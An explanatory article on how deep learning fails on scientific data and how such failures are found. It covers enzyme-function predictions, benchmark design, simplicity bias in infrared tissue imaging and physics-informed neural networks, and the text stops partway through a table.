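# How deep learning fails on scientific data, and how such failures are found when the right answer is unknown

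## How do scientific datasets differ from standard benchmarks?

In 2023, bioengineers used a neural network to predict the chemical function of 464 uncharacterised proteins from the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The network labelled one of them as the enzyme that makes mycothiol, a molecule *E. coli* does not produce. In *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* (2025), de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues checked 453 of the predictions by hand and found that 245 (54%) conflicted with existing evidence.

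The network's test results had given little warning of this. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers*, had tested it on about two million enzymes held back from training, and it scored 0.96 out of a possible 1. A *hidden failure* is a wrong output that the normal checks on a model do not flag.

Deep learning, the technique behind this network, is the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. Researchers developed it largely on photographs and text. Scientists now use it in most of the natural sciences, including to forecast weather, screen materials, sort particle collisions and reconstruct medical images. They also adopted the usual ways of testing these networks, which do not always suit scientific data.

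### Training, testing and ground truth

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. In supervised learning, the most common way to train one, developers supply example inputs with their correct outputs, such as a photograph with the word "dog" or a protein's sequence with its function. The correct output is called the *ground truth*. Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps, gradually reducing the average error on the examples.

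A large enough network can memorise its training examples, so a low error on them doesn't show that it will do well on new data. Developers therefore hold back a validation set, which they use to choose settings such as the network's size, and a test set, which they use for a final score.

A *benchmark* is a fixed dataset with known answers that different groups can use to score and compare their models. ImageNet, the classic case, holds over 14 million images from the web, which paid workers labelled online (Hey, Butler and colleagues, 2019, *Machine Learning and Big Scientific Data*). Its annual competition used roughly 1.2 million images for training, 50,000 for validation and 150,000 for testing.

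What does a good test score actually tell anyone? Suppose the test set holds n examples drawn at random from some population P. The test error is

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is the network's output for input xᵢ, yᵢ is the ground truth, and ℓ measures how bad the mistake is. This number estimates the average error over the whole of P, and its statistical uncertainty shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With 10,000 test cases and an error rate of 5%, the uncertainty is about 0.2 percentage points, which is very good.

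A test score estimates how well a network performs on the population P from which the test set was drawn. If scientists then use the network on data from a different population Q, the estimate no longer applies. The difference between the two populations is called a *distribution shift*. Adding more test examples from P doesn't correct for it, because they only make the estimate for P more precise.

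Something like this probably happened with the bacterial proteins. Kim and colleagues trained and tested their network on known enzymes. The uncharacterised proteins were a different population, and some were not enzymes. The network labelled twelve of them as histidine kinases, a common type of signalling enzyme, although none resembles the histidine kinase families and one is a transport protein. de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues suggest that when a sequence contained no useful information, the network defaulted to labels that were frequent in training. They counted 166 predictions as correct, but 136 of those repeated functions already recorded in the main protein database.

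### What an average score can hide

Even without any distribution shift, a single score can mislead. Take an invented survey of 10,000 changing points of light in the sky, of which 100 are exploding stars and the rest are ordinary variable stars. The astronomer wants the explosions. Two networks sort the objects:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Explosions found, out of 100 | 0 | 99 |
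| Ordinary stars wrongly flagged, out of 9,900 | 0 | 99 |
| Total errors | 100 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 99% |

Network A labels all 10,000 cases ordinary, so it is 99% accurate but misses all 100 explosions that the astronomer wants to find. Network B has the same accuracy but is far more useful. Half of its 198 alerts are false, but an astronomer who follows them all up with a telescope will find 99 of the 100 explosions.

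The enzyme network shows a milder version of the same effect. Its score of 0.96 is an F1 score, which combines the proportion of assigned labels that are right with the proportion of true labels that the network finds. Kim and colleagues computed it by pooling all the test proteins, so common enzyme types dominate the score. When they gave each type equal weight, the score fell to 0.81. Types with fewer training sequences tended to score worse, and presumably many of the proteins that nobody has identified belong to rare types.

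Breaking a score down by group can show where a model fails. *UNIStainNet* (2026) does this for a network that takes an image of breast tissue in a standard dye and predicts how the tissue would look under a different stain. On one dataset, the failure rate was 2.1% in invasive carcinoma and 25.9% in fatty tissue. The failures were mostly outside the tumours, which is better than the reverse, but a pathologist could not have learned this from the overall average. The breakdown also requires someone to think of the relevant groups beforehand.

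Scores for numerical predictions have a similar weakness. *Matbench Discovery* (Riebesell, Goodall and Benner, 2023) compared models that predict the energy of crystals to find stable ones. A crystal counts as stable if no combination of competing materials made from the same elements has a lower energy. A model with a small average energy error can still produce many false positives, because a small error is enough to make a crystal look stable if its true energy is just above the threshold for stability.

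### How the data themselves differ

The numbers in a scientific dataset are usually measurements. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat if its brightness is doubled, and developers of image networks often alter brightness to make training more robust. In a telescope image, each pixel records flux, the amount of light received, so doubling the values describes a galaxy twice as bright. The same holds for infrared images of tissue. Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anatomy of a failure* that the pixels in these images encode physical and chemical properties.

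Scientific images can also hold far more numbers per pixel. A colour photograph has three channels (red, green and blue), each normally stored in 256 steps. *The Multimodal Universe* (Angeloudi, Audenaert and colleagues, 2024) assembles 100 terabytes of astronomical data, including 12,000 galaxy images with 4,563 channels each. The bright and faint objects in an astronomical image typically differ in brightness by several orders of magnitude, so converting the image to 256 steps would lose much of the faint detail. Satellite images share these features to a lesser degree. *Mission Critical* (2024) notes that common software libraries offer pretrained networks only for three-channel images, so these networks cannot be used for most satellite datasets. The National Academies' *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025) describes simulations for reactors, fusion and the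 Earth system in which a single example holds millions to trillions of values.

Scientific data are often harder to label than photographs, because a person can recognise a dog in a picture but not the mass of a particle in a detector record. Scientists therefore often use a *simulator* (also called a forward model), a program that computes what would be observed if the physical quantities had given values. They choose the quantities and run the program, which gives them an input with a perfect label. Simulators can also produce far more data than is available from observation. In the astronomical collection, one simulated set has 3.5 million objects that vary in brightness, while several of the real supernova samples have between 100 and 400. But this method in a sense builds in distribution shift. Thiyagalingam, Shankar and colleagues (2021) explain in *Scientific Machine Learning Benchmarks*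 that the simulated data may not represent the real data, and a network trained on them may then do poorly in use.

Scientific measurements generally come with a stated noise level, which web photographs lack. Angeloudi and colleagues include a noise estimate with each image and spectrum. Suppose a network predicts a flux of 105 and the instrument measured 100. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, the two agree; if it is 1, they differ by five standard deviations and something is wrong. An ordinary error score ignores the noise, so it is the same in both cases.

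Physical laws also restrict which outputs are possible. For example, the total mass of gas in a sealed box stays constant. A network that forecasts the gas step by step might lose a thousandth of the mass at each step. That error is too small to notice in a one-step score, but after a thousand steps about 63% of the gas would be gone. Outputs must also respect symmetries. Rotating a wind map requires rotating every arrow as well as moving the pixels, whereas a photograph only needs its pixels moved. Standard networks don't have these rules built in, although researchers can add them.

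Mistakes are also often harder to notice in scientific data than in standard benchmarks. Anyone can see that a network has mislabeled a dog as a bus. Cheng (2022), in *Bridging Machine Learning and Sciences*, observes that scientific data often come in forms people cannot read, so finding a failure takes extra tools, theory or expert-designed quantities. For example, only someone who knows or looks up which molecules *E. coli* makes would notice the mycothiol error. Mistakes can be hard to notice even in images, because a reconstructed image can contain a hallucination, a realistic detail that is not present in the object.

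Finally, scientists often want answers about things unlike those in their existing data, such as materials not yet catalogued. Researchers hope that large pretrained scientific models will carry over to new physical regimes and geometries with little adjustment, but the National Academies judged in 2025 that this ability "remains largely aspirational in practice". They also reported that performance drops when the physical setting changes, or even when the same problem is computed on a different grid.

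Training on photographs can still help with scientific images. Angeloudi and colleagues list results for a task in which networks sort galaxy images into ten shapes. One network design reached 75.6% accuracy when trained from scratch, 83.9% after earlier training on ImageNet photographs, and 89.3% after earlier training on galaxies. This task suits networks trained on photographs, though, because it uses galaxy images converted to ordinary colour and labels that people assigned by eye. Some differences between scientific data and standard benchmarks also help scientists. As Cheng notes, laboratory conditions can keep out disturbances that are unavoidable in everyday images, and simulators can often produce as many labelled examples as the available computing allows.

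### Benchmarks built for science

Several groups have built benchmarks from scientific data. Ohana, McCabe and colleagues (2024) built *The Well* to supply simulations difficult enough to be a fair challenge. It contains 15 terabytes of data in 16 datasets, covering subjects including sound waves, convection, biological fluids and supernova explosions. The basic task is to predict a system's next state from its states at a few earlier moments. For each dataset, the builders randomly assigned 80% of the simulation runs to training, 10% to validation and 10% to testing.

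The headline measure is a scaled error,

VRMSE = √( mean of (û − u)² / mean of (u − ū)² ),

where u is the simulated value, û the prediction and ū the average of u. A perfect forecast scores 0. A forecast that gives the average value everywhere scores 1, so anything above 1 is worse than no forecast at all in a fairly literal sense.

Ohana and colleagues trained each of four standard networks for only 12 hours on a single processor, so the results describe off-the-shelf methods, not the best possible ones. On a fluid full of self-propelled particles, the lowest error for a single step was 0.10. When the networks ran on their own predictions, the lowest error over steps 6 to 12 was 2.11. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the longer forecasts always began at the start of a simulation while the single steps came from anywhere within it, but that difference alone is unlikely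 to explain so large a gap. For a layer of fluid heated from below, all four networks had errors above 10 on the longer forecasts. The collection's software can also split the error by physical quantity. In a simulation of hot and cold gas mixing, most of the error was in the pressure, which an average over all quantities would have obscured.

A collection like this can measure how closely a network reproduces a simulator's output on new runs of the same kind, but not how closely the simulator matches nature. Because the runs are split at random, test runs come from much the same range of conditions as training runs, and the standard score reflects performance within that range. Ohana and colleagues do suggest using the data to study generalisation. Some datasets are also small. The one on the aftermath of a neutron-star merger has eight runs, so a tenth of it, held out for testing, is about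 one run. Ohana and colleagues also point out that they often used two-dimensional simulations, although real applications are almost always three-dimensional.

MLCommons, a consortium that runs machine learning benchmarks, also sorts existing scientific benchmarks by quality. In *An MLCommons Scientific Benchmarks Ontology*, Hawks, von Laszewski and colleagues (2025) say a proper benchmark needs a clear task, a dataset with fixed training, validation and test sets, a specified measure of performance, a worked reference solution, and instructions for reproducing it. They rate each benchmark from 0 to 5 in six categories (software, task, data, measures, reference solution and documentation) and endorse those that average at least 4.5.

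These checks are useful, because Hawks and colleagues found many so-called benchmarks with no concrete task, undefined measures or code that did not reproduce. But an endorsement certifies that a comparison is orderly, not that the winner will work in the laboratory. Of the 30 points, two depend on whether the measure captures a solution's performance, and a benchmark could lose both and still average 4.67. None depends on whether the test data resemble the data that scientists will meet in use. Ferguson, LaFleur and colleagues (2025), writing on behalf of a large workshop of researchers in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences*, also warn of the wider risk that benchmarks can draw effort towards one problem and reward narrow solutions that do not generalise.

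### When the correct answer is missing

Every benchmark score requires ground truth. When a model is put to use, the ground truth is usually missing, because the model is needed to predict things people don't already know. How much this matters depends on whether the right answer becomes known later.

A forecaster can compare each prediction of tomorrow's weather with the observations a day later and build up thousands of comparisons in a year. This is about as good as a test can be, because it uses data from real conditions. But the result comes only after people have acted on the forecast, and comparisons accumulate very slowly for an event that strikes a given place once in fifty years.

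In chemistry and biology, the right answer can often be found, but it may take a long quantum-mechanical calculation for a molecule or weeks of laboratory work for a protein. The tester can therefore check only some predictions and has to choose which. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. If 300 randomly chosen predictions all prove correct, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the rest are wrong. A small sample leaves much more uncertainty. Kim and colleagues tested three of their 464 protein predictions in the laboratory and reported that all three were right. Even if they had picked the three at random, that result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%.

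The choice of which cases to check can also bias the result. In a materials search, scientists typically run the computationally demanding calculation only on crystals that the network has marked as promising. This exposes false positives, but scientists won't learn of the stable crystals that the network wrongly rejected unless they also check a sample of the rejects.

Even a laboratory test may give an incomplete answer. One of the three tested proteins, YciO, performed the predicted reaction in a test tube. But De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues point out that its activity was more than 10,000 times weaker than that of the enzyme known to perform this reaction, and that experiments in living cells show the two proteins do not have the same function.

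For some quantities, the true value is never known. Cosmologists infer the parameters of the universe, such as its density of matter, by comparing observations with simulations, and they have no more direct source to check the results against. A doctor looking at a reconstructed scan of a patient's head cannot normally open the skull to compare. Testers can still create cases with a known answer. A cosmologist can choose parameter values, simulate the sky they would produce, and see whether the network recovers them. A medical physicist can scan an artificial object of known construction. These tests can expose a faulty method, but passing them is evidence of accuracy on real data only to the extent that the simulated sky or artificial head resembles the real one. On real data, testers have only indirect evidence, such as whether the output obeys physical laws, whether it would reproduce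 the measurements, and whether independent methods give the same answer. Independent methods can agree and still be wrong, particularly if they were all trained on data from the same simulator.

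## Why can a network do worse with richer scientific images?

Pathologists usually look for cancer by examining a thin slice of tissue stained with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), dyes that turn cell nuclei blue or purple and the surrounding material pink. Infrared imaging gives chemical information without dye. Molecules absorb infrared light at frequencies that depend on their chemical bonds, so each point in the tissue has a spectrum that reflects its mix of proteins, nucleic acids and fats. Bhargava (2023) argued in *Digital Histopathology by Infrared Spectroscopic Imaging* that combining these measurements with AI could transform a practice that still relies largely on people inspecting shapes in stained tissue.

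Oh and colleagues tested whether a standard network benefits from the extra information in infrared images. The network detected tumours less accurately in these images than in ordinary photographs of the same stained tissue.

### The same tissue imaged twice

Infrared imaging leaves the tissue intact, so Oh and colleagues could scan each slice before staining and photographing it. They used 51 prostate slices from 14 patients. The infrared images had ten channels, one for each band of the spectrum, and the photographs had the usual three. After aligning the two sets, the team cut them into 9,639 matching tiles, each about a millimetre wide, and labelled 31% of the tiles as containing tumour.

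They then trained a ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network with 50 layers, on each set. Each layer slides small filters across the image, and later layers combine the results of earlier ones, so the network can detect edges, then textures, then larger shapes. The team trained it from scratch, so earlier training on photographs could not have biased it. They repeated the experiment on 15 random splits, each with about 70% of the patients for training and the rest for testing.

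| Input to the network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of stained tissue | 90.1% | 83.9% |
| Infrared images | 87.6% | 76.4% |
| Stained images computed from infrared | 89.5% | 83.2% |

For the last row, the team trained another network to turn an infrared image into a picture of how the tissue would look when stained (virtual staining). They then trained a new ResNet50 on these computed pictures. The result rules out the obvious explanation, that the infrared images lacked the necessary information. If Y is the correct label, X the infrared image and g(X) the computed picture, then

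I(Y; g(X)) ≤ I(Y; X),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. This rule is called the data processing inequality. In plain terms, converting an image can lose information about the tumour but can't create any. Since the computed pictures supported 83.2% accuracy, the infrared images must have contained enough information for at least that. The argument does assume that the converter had not trained on the test patients' stained photographs, which it might otherwise have partly memorised.

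Converting in the other direction, from stained to infrared, worked less reliably. This suggests that the infrared images contain most of the information in the photographs, as well as some that the photographs lack.

The team knew a better score was possible only because they also tested matched photographs. With the infrared images alone, they would probably have noticed nothing wrong. A network that always answered "no tumour" would score about 69%, so 76.4% looks like modest success on a hard task. The fall from 87.6% in training looks like overfitting, which is common with few patients.

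### What the infrared network had learned

To find out which parts of the image mattered, Oh and colleagues altered the test images and measured how much each network's predicted probabilities changed. They first tested spatial frequencies, which range from low (broad gradients across the tile) to high (fine details such as edges and texture). Fine detail accounted for about 57% of the stained-tissue network's total response, but only 8% of the infrared network's. Over 70% of the infrared network's response came from patterns that repeat fewer than 3.5 times across the tile.

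They also disturbed colour by altering the channels separately, texture by blurring, and shape by cutting the tile into squares and shuffling them. In an infrared image, "colour" means the relative strengths of the ten bands. Each cue contributed more than 20% of the stained-tissue network's response. For the infrared network, colour contributed 79%, shape 20% and texture 1%.

Tests that blur or shuffle images are somewhat imprecise. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that blurring leaves some texture behind and that shuffling creates artificial edges between blocks, which may also affect the network's output.

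The next experiment avoids most of that problem because Oh and colleagues retrained the networks. They reduced the resolution step by step until each tile was one uniform patch showing its average spectrum. This is an extreme form of *coarse-graining*, the removal of small scales or other detail from data. The stained-tissue networks lost more than 20 points of test accuracy, while the infrared networks lost less than half a point. The infrared networks trained on full images also gave the same answer as those trained on average spectra for 84% of the test tiles.

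The infrared network, given a complete image, did about as well as a network given ten numbers. Its training accuracy was 87.6%, compared with 82.6% for average spectra, so it had learned something from the spatial detail. But this did not carry over to new patients.

The team also compared the activity in every pair of layers. The layers did different work in the stained-tissue network, but the infrared network left much of its depth unused. Its layers stayed very similar from beginning to end, and resetting a whole layer to random values did less damage than in the stained-tissue network.

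To test whether ten channels were too many, the team compressed them to three, using three different methods, and retrained the network. Test accuracy was 69.6%, 68.5% and 74.3%, all lower than with ten channels.

### Simplicity bias

Many settings of a large network's parameters can fit the same training data equally well. *Inductive bias* is the tendency of a network and its training method to prefer some of these solutions over others. One example is *simplicity bias*, a preference for simple patterns. It is often useful, and it helps explain why a network large enough to memorise its examples usually learns something more general.

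Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed how strongly networks can prefer simple features. They made images by stacking a handwritten digit on a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. The networks used only the digit. Swapping the photographs at random had no effect on their answers, although a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

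Shah and colleagues also tested a case in which the simplest cue was less accurate than the others. They measured a cue's complexity by the fewest straight pieces needed to form the boundary between the classes. One cue needed a single piece and predicted the class correctly 95% of the time, while several others needed six pieces and were always correct. The networks used only the simple cue and scored about 95%. When the simple cue was removed, the same networks learned the harder cues and reached 100%.

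Oh and colleagues propose that something similar happens with infrared images of tissue. Early in training, both networks learn to use colour, because it is available directly from the pixel values. In stained tissue, average colour separates tumour from healthy tissue poorly, so the network still misclassifies many examples and training keeps pushing it towards spatial patterns. In infrared images, the average spectrum alone is enough to fit about five in six training tiles.

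Training then does little to teach the network anything more. With the usual error measure for classification, each example pushes the network's output in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already assigns to the correct label. Once the spectrum has brought p to 0.95, the example pushes with a twentieth of the maximum strength. Only the leftover tiles still push hard, and there are too few of them to make the network learn, say, the shape of a gland. The network tends to fit them with slight variations on the spectral patterns it already has, and these variations often fail on new patients.

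Several observations fit this explanation. When the team ranked training tiles by difficulty, stained-tissue networks relied more on texture and fine detail for the harder ones, while infrared networks kept relying on colour. The team also trained a separate network on each of the ten infrared bands. The more useful a band's average value was for finding tumours, the less its network responded to fine detail, as the explanation predicts, although this is a correlation across only ten bands. A network trained on virtually stained images, in which the colours of a dye replace the informative spectrum, responded to fine detail about as much as one trained on real photographs.

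Simplicity bias is also a common cause of *shortcut learning*. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real use. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a network that seemed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on markers that differed between hospitals, some of which had more pneumonia than others. Shah and colleagues link simplicity bias to adversarial perturbations, which are small input changes chosen to alter a model's output as much as possible.

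The infrared spectrum reflects real chemistry and helps identify cancer in new patients, whereas the hospital marker in the X-rays has nothing to do with the lungs. But the spectrum predicts cancer well enough that the network doesn't learn to use the other information in the images.

### Small tumours and misplaced confidence

Small tumours are especially hard to detect from an average spectrum. If a tumour fills 5% of a tile, it contributes only 5% of the average, and the healthy tissue masks its signal. Oh and colleagues found that infrared networks did markedly worse than stained-tissue networks on tiles where the tumour took up little of the area. Some of the most important tasks in pathology involve detecting small areas of tumour, such as a tiny deposit of cancer that has spread to a lymph node.

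The team also mapped which parts of each tumour tile most influenced the prediction. Maps from the infrared networks more often missed the tumour altogether. The tissue around a tumour can also hold clues, so this isn't always a mistake, but a pathologist would have good reason to distrust such a prediction even when it was right.

The infrared networks also gave less reliable estimates of their own uncertainty. A network is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 80% confidence, for example, are right 80% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 16 percentage points for infrared and 11 for stained tissue. The team then tried 11 ways of identifying the cases in which the model itself was least reliable, and all of them worked less well on infrared. A clinic that sent only the doubtful cases to a human expert would therefore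 miss more errors with infrared.

### Attempts to repair it

Oh and colleagues tried 19 general-purpose methods for making networks more robust. All of them helped, by between 0.1 and 4.0 points, and none reached the accuracy of virtual staining. Some of the results were:

| Method, applied to infrared | Test accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Focal loss: give more weight to examples the network is unsure of | 76.5% | 0.1 |
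| Three newer network designs | 77.3–78.9% | 0.9–2.5 |
| Colour jitter: randomly alter the channels in training | 79.7% | 3.3 |
| Feature sieve: suppress what early layers can predict | 80.0% | 3.6 |
| Just Train Twice: retrain with more weight on earlier mistakes | 80.4% | 4.0 |
| Virtual staining alone | 83.2% | 6.8 |
| Infrared and virtual staining combined | 84.7% | 8.3 |

Most of these methods come from work on photographs, where the easy cue is often misleading. A network might recognise cows by the grass they stand on, and suppressing the grass forces it to rely on the cow itself. In infrared images of tissue, suppressing the easy cue also discards real evidence of cancer. *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (2023), which introduced the sieve, acknowledges that a simple feature may be the best one available in some datasets.

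The combined method in the last row processes the infrared image and its virtually stained version in separate networks and merges the results at the end. Its score was 0.8 points higher than the score for real stained tissue, a difference far too small to mean much with so few patients. Further gains may be possible, because on about 6% of tiles only the infrared networks gave the right answer. But virtual staining requires paired images of the same sample, and many sciences have no equivalent of the stained photograph.

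### How general is the failure?

The study covers one tissue, one microscope and 14 patients. The 95% intervals were ±5.0 points for the infrared score and ±3.9 for the stained-tissue score, so they overlap slightly. Each split tests on only about four patients, and all 15 splits draw on the same 14 people, so repeating them gives little evidence about results in a new group of patients. The collapse to average spectra is stronger evidence than the gap in accuracy because it showed such a large contrast.

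The labels may also have given the photographs an advantage. Experts marked the tumours on stained images, so any mistakes they made would tend to follow what stained tissue looks like. Oh and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the gap. It can't explain all of the failure, because the virtual staining shows that the infrared data also contained the patterns behind those labels.

Other infrared studies have had better results. *Leveraging mid-infrared spectroscopic imaging and deep learning for tissue subtype classification* (2022) reports that a network combining spatial and spectral information scored 0.98 on ovarian tissue, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In *Spatial-spectral deep learning for prostate cancer tissue classification in infrared spectroscopy*, O'Leary, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) found that models performed better when they could take in a wider area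 of tissue, which is nearly the opposite of what Oh and colleagues found.

In the two prostate studies, O'Leary and colleagues trained their networks to classify individual pixels, while Oh and colleagues gave one label to each tile of 65,536 pixels. Oh and colleagues suggest that a network trained on denser labels has too many errors to correct with spectral tricks, so it has to learn spatial structure. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training on the same tissue with both kinds of label.

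The amount of data probably matters too. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest total description,

length of the rule + length of the data, given the rule.

A complex rule takes longer to state than a simple one but saves a little on every example. If it takes 5,000 extra bits to state and saves 0.1 bits per example, the total description is shorter overall only beyond 50,000 examples. Kasetty and colleagues found that, on partly artificial data, networks switched from simple to complex features in the order this theory predicts. If the same holds for infrared images of tissue, a much larger collection of patients might fix the failure without any new method. But the theory also predicts that in some cases a larger dataset leads a network to learn complex cues that are unreliable.

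### Are standard methods fitted to human vision?

Oh and colleagues argue more broadly that researchers have kept the methods that do well on photographs and dropped the rest, so supposedly generic deep learning has gradually become adapted to human colour vision.

There is decent evidence that standard designs suit popular benchmarks. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to redesign the activation function, which each unit of a network applies to its input. On well-known image classification datasets, the redesigned function brought almost no improvement and was very close to one already in wide use. On tables of data and tasks with a numerical output, the redesigned functions did clearly better because they helped the network fit more complex patterns. Teney and colleagues conclude that researchers used trial and error to reach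 designs well tuned to popular tasks.

The link to human vision in particular is weaker. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet50 design on different kinds of image. It relied mostly on shape in everyday photographs, relied more on colour in medical images, and was most sensitive to texture in aerial and satellite images, so the cues seem to depend heavily on the data. The network also responded differently from people to altered photographs. When the researchers scrambled local shapes, a standard ResNet50 kept 28% of its accuracy, while human volunteers kept 76%. Shah and colleagues also found extreme simplicity bias on some data that were plain lists of numbers rather than images.

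Training on photographs also transfers surprisingly well to some scientific images, as it did for the galaxy shapes. In *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a large network trained only on natural images. They left its parameters fixed and trained small add-ons for each medical task. On several tasks it beat networks built for medicine. It did poorly on electron microscopy, on PET scans (which track a radioactive tracer in the body) and on whole slides of tissue. Pathologists read these colour slides by eye, so the network's weaknesses don't fully match the limits of human vision.

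Success on photographs seems to be a poor guide to which network will do best on scientific images. *BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) compared 46 networks on ecology tasks, using images from sources such as drones, microscopes and camera traps. Accuracy on ImageNet explained only 34% of the variation in their scores. Among networks with more than 75% accuracy on ImageNet, 30% of the ranking based on that accuracy was wrong for the ecology tasks.

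Scientists can check for this kind of failure by comparing a network with something much simpler. In *Deep Learning for BioImaging*, Svatko, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) propose baselines for microscopy that include untrained networks. Retraining on average spectra is a similar check, and it would have revealed a problem with the infrared network even without the stained photographs. It still needs labelled test data, and it can show only that a network isn't using spatial detail, not whether that detail would have helped.

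## Why do networks trained to solve physical equations fail?

Many laws of physics are partial differential equations, which relate how a quantity changes in time to how it varies in space. Solving one means finding a function, such as the temperature at every place and moment, that satisfies the equation and matches given values at the start and at the edges. Conventional solvers usually divide space into a grid and move forward in small time steps. This can take a lot of computation, so researchers have tried to train neural networks to solve the equations faster.

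A network can train on an equation even when the right answer is unknown. Its developers put each proposed solution into the equation and calculate the *residual*, the amount by which the solution fails to satisfy it, so they need no labelled examples. They can watch the residual shrink during training, but a network can reach a tiny residual with a solution that is almost entirely wrong.

### Training on an equation

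A *physics-informed neural network* takes a place x and a time t as input, and outputs an estimate û(x,t) of the solution. The training software picks a set of sample points in space and time, called collocation points, and finds the residual at each one by differentiating the network. If the equation is D[u] = 0 and the starting and boundary conditions are B[u] = 0, training reduces the loss

L = mean of (D[û])² over the collocation points + mean of (B[û])² over points at the start and edges.

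The first term is the mean squared residual. The second measures how far the network's output is from the starting and boundary values. Developers often give the two terms different weights.

A physics-informed network solves one problem and has to be trained again for each new starting condition. A *neural operator* instead maps an input function, such as the initial state of a fluid, to the solution, so one trained network can handle a family of problems. It usually learns from many example solutions computed with a conventional solver.

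### A wrong answer with no residual

The convection equation describes something carried along at a constant speed β, such as dye in a stream:

u_t + βu_x = 0, with u(x,0) = sin x.

Here u_t is the rate of change in time and u_x is the slope in space. In the standard test, x runs from 0 to 2π, t runs from 0 to 1, and a wave that leaves on the right re-enters on the left. The solution is u = sin(x − βt), the starting wave moving right at speed β. It satisfies the equation because u_t = −β cos(x − βt) and βu_x = β cos(x − βt) add up to zero. At β = 30, the wave goes round the domain almost five times.

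The function u = 0 also satisfies the equation. Both of its derivatives are zero, so its residual is zero everywhere. Its loss is above zero only because it doesn't match sin x at the start.

A network can also reach zero loss with a wrong solution if the collocation points miss the region where it violates the equation. Suppose it matches sin x at t = 0, falls steadily to zero by t = 0.0001, and stays there. If the software has scattered 1,000 collocation points at random, there is about a 90% chance that none of them lies in that interval. The loss is then zero, although the solution is wrong for 99.99% of the time covered. The mean squared residual over the whole domain would be about 5,000. If the fall were twice as fast, the mean would double to 10,000 and the loss would still be zero. *On the convergence of PINNs* (2023) proves that the training loss can approach zero even while the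 loss averaged over the whole domain is infinite.

An observer moving with the wave would see the network's output change at a rate equal to the residual, so the output can't go from the right value to zero without a large residual somewhere. The loss leaves it out only because no sampled point falls where it occurs. Methods that calculate a guaranteed error bound from a residual, including computer-assisted proofs, must therefore also bound the residual between the sampled points.

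Real networks are fairly smooth and would rarely fall this abruptly, but *Mitigating Propagation Failures in Physics-informed Neural Networks using Retain-Resample-Release (R3) Sampling* (2022) suggests how they end up with a similar result. The loss fixes the correct values only at the start and edges, and these values have to spread inwards during training as neighbouring points adjust to one another. If interior points settle on zero first, the zero can spread instead. *ProPINN* (2025) traces the problem to the residual, which constrains how the derivatives relate to each other but not the values of the solution.

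### Why training stops at the wrong answer

Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues made the problem widely known in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks* (2021). They trained a small network, with four layers of 50 units, on the convection equation and compared its output with the exact solution. They ran each case at least ten times. A network that output zero everywhere would have a relative error of 100%.

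| Speed β | Error, ordinary training | Error, gradual training |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 90% | 2.0% |
| 40 | 96% | 5.3% |

In gradual training, the team trained the network at a low β, then raised β in stages, starting each stage from the parameters found in the previous one. The network was the same in both columns, so it could represent the solution, but ordinary training had failed to find it. It also helped to solve for a short stretch of time and use the result as the start of the next stretch. In one case with both reaction and diffusion, this cut the error from 94% to 2.4%.

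Krishnapriyan and colleagues concluded that the residual term makes the loss hard to minimise. They plotted the loss as a surface over the network's parameters. At a speed of β = 1 the surface was smooth, but at higher speeds it became rugged and training got stuck. Changing the weight of the residual term affected the error but did not solve the problem.

Later studies dispute this explanation. In *FP64 is All You Need*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute the failures to rounding. Deep learning software normally stores each number with 32 bits, which is enough for photographs. The usual training algorithm for physics-informed networks stops when it can no longer detect an improvement, and with 32 bits this happened too early. On the convection equation, training failed from all 2,000 random starting points that Xu and colleagues tried. When they resumed training a failed network with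 64 bits, the loss fell only slightly but the error fell steeply. A barrier in the loss landscape would have prevented this. With 64 bits, ordinary networks solved all four test equations.

*PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting* (2026) gives a third explanation, that the networks fit the sampled points at the expense of everywhere else. It argues that the 64-bit networks succeed partly because they use so many sampled points, and that a penalty against overfitting gives similar results with a fraction of them.

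### Mapping the failures

Each of these studies looked mainly at one kind of network, and difficulty depends on both the equation and the amount of training data. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Multi-regime Patterns in SciML*, varied both together. They covered five families of model:

- physics-informed networks
- Fourier neural operators, which represent fields as sums of waves
- physics-informed neural operators, which add a residual term to the loss
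- neural ordinary differential equations, in which a network learns a system's rate of change and a conventional routine steps it forward
- a physics-informed version of these

For each family, the team drew a pair of maps. One axis was a physical parameter that makes the problem harder, such as β, and the other was the number of collocation points or training examples. At each position they trained a network three or five times, and recorded the average training loss on one map and the average test error on the other. Three regimes appeared in every family:

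| Regime | Training loss | Test error | Where it usually occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | Low | Low | Easy physics, plenty of data |
| Under-trained | High | High | Hard physics, even with plenty of data |
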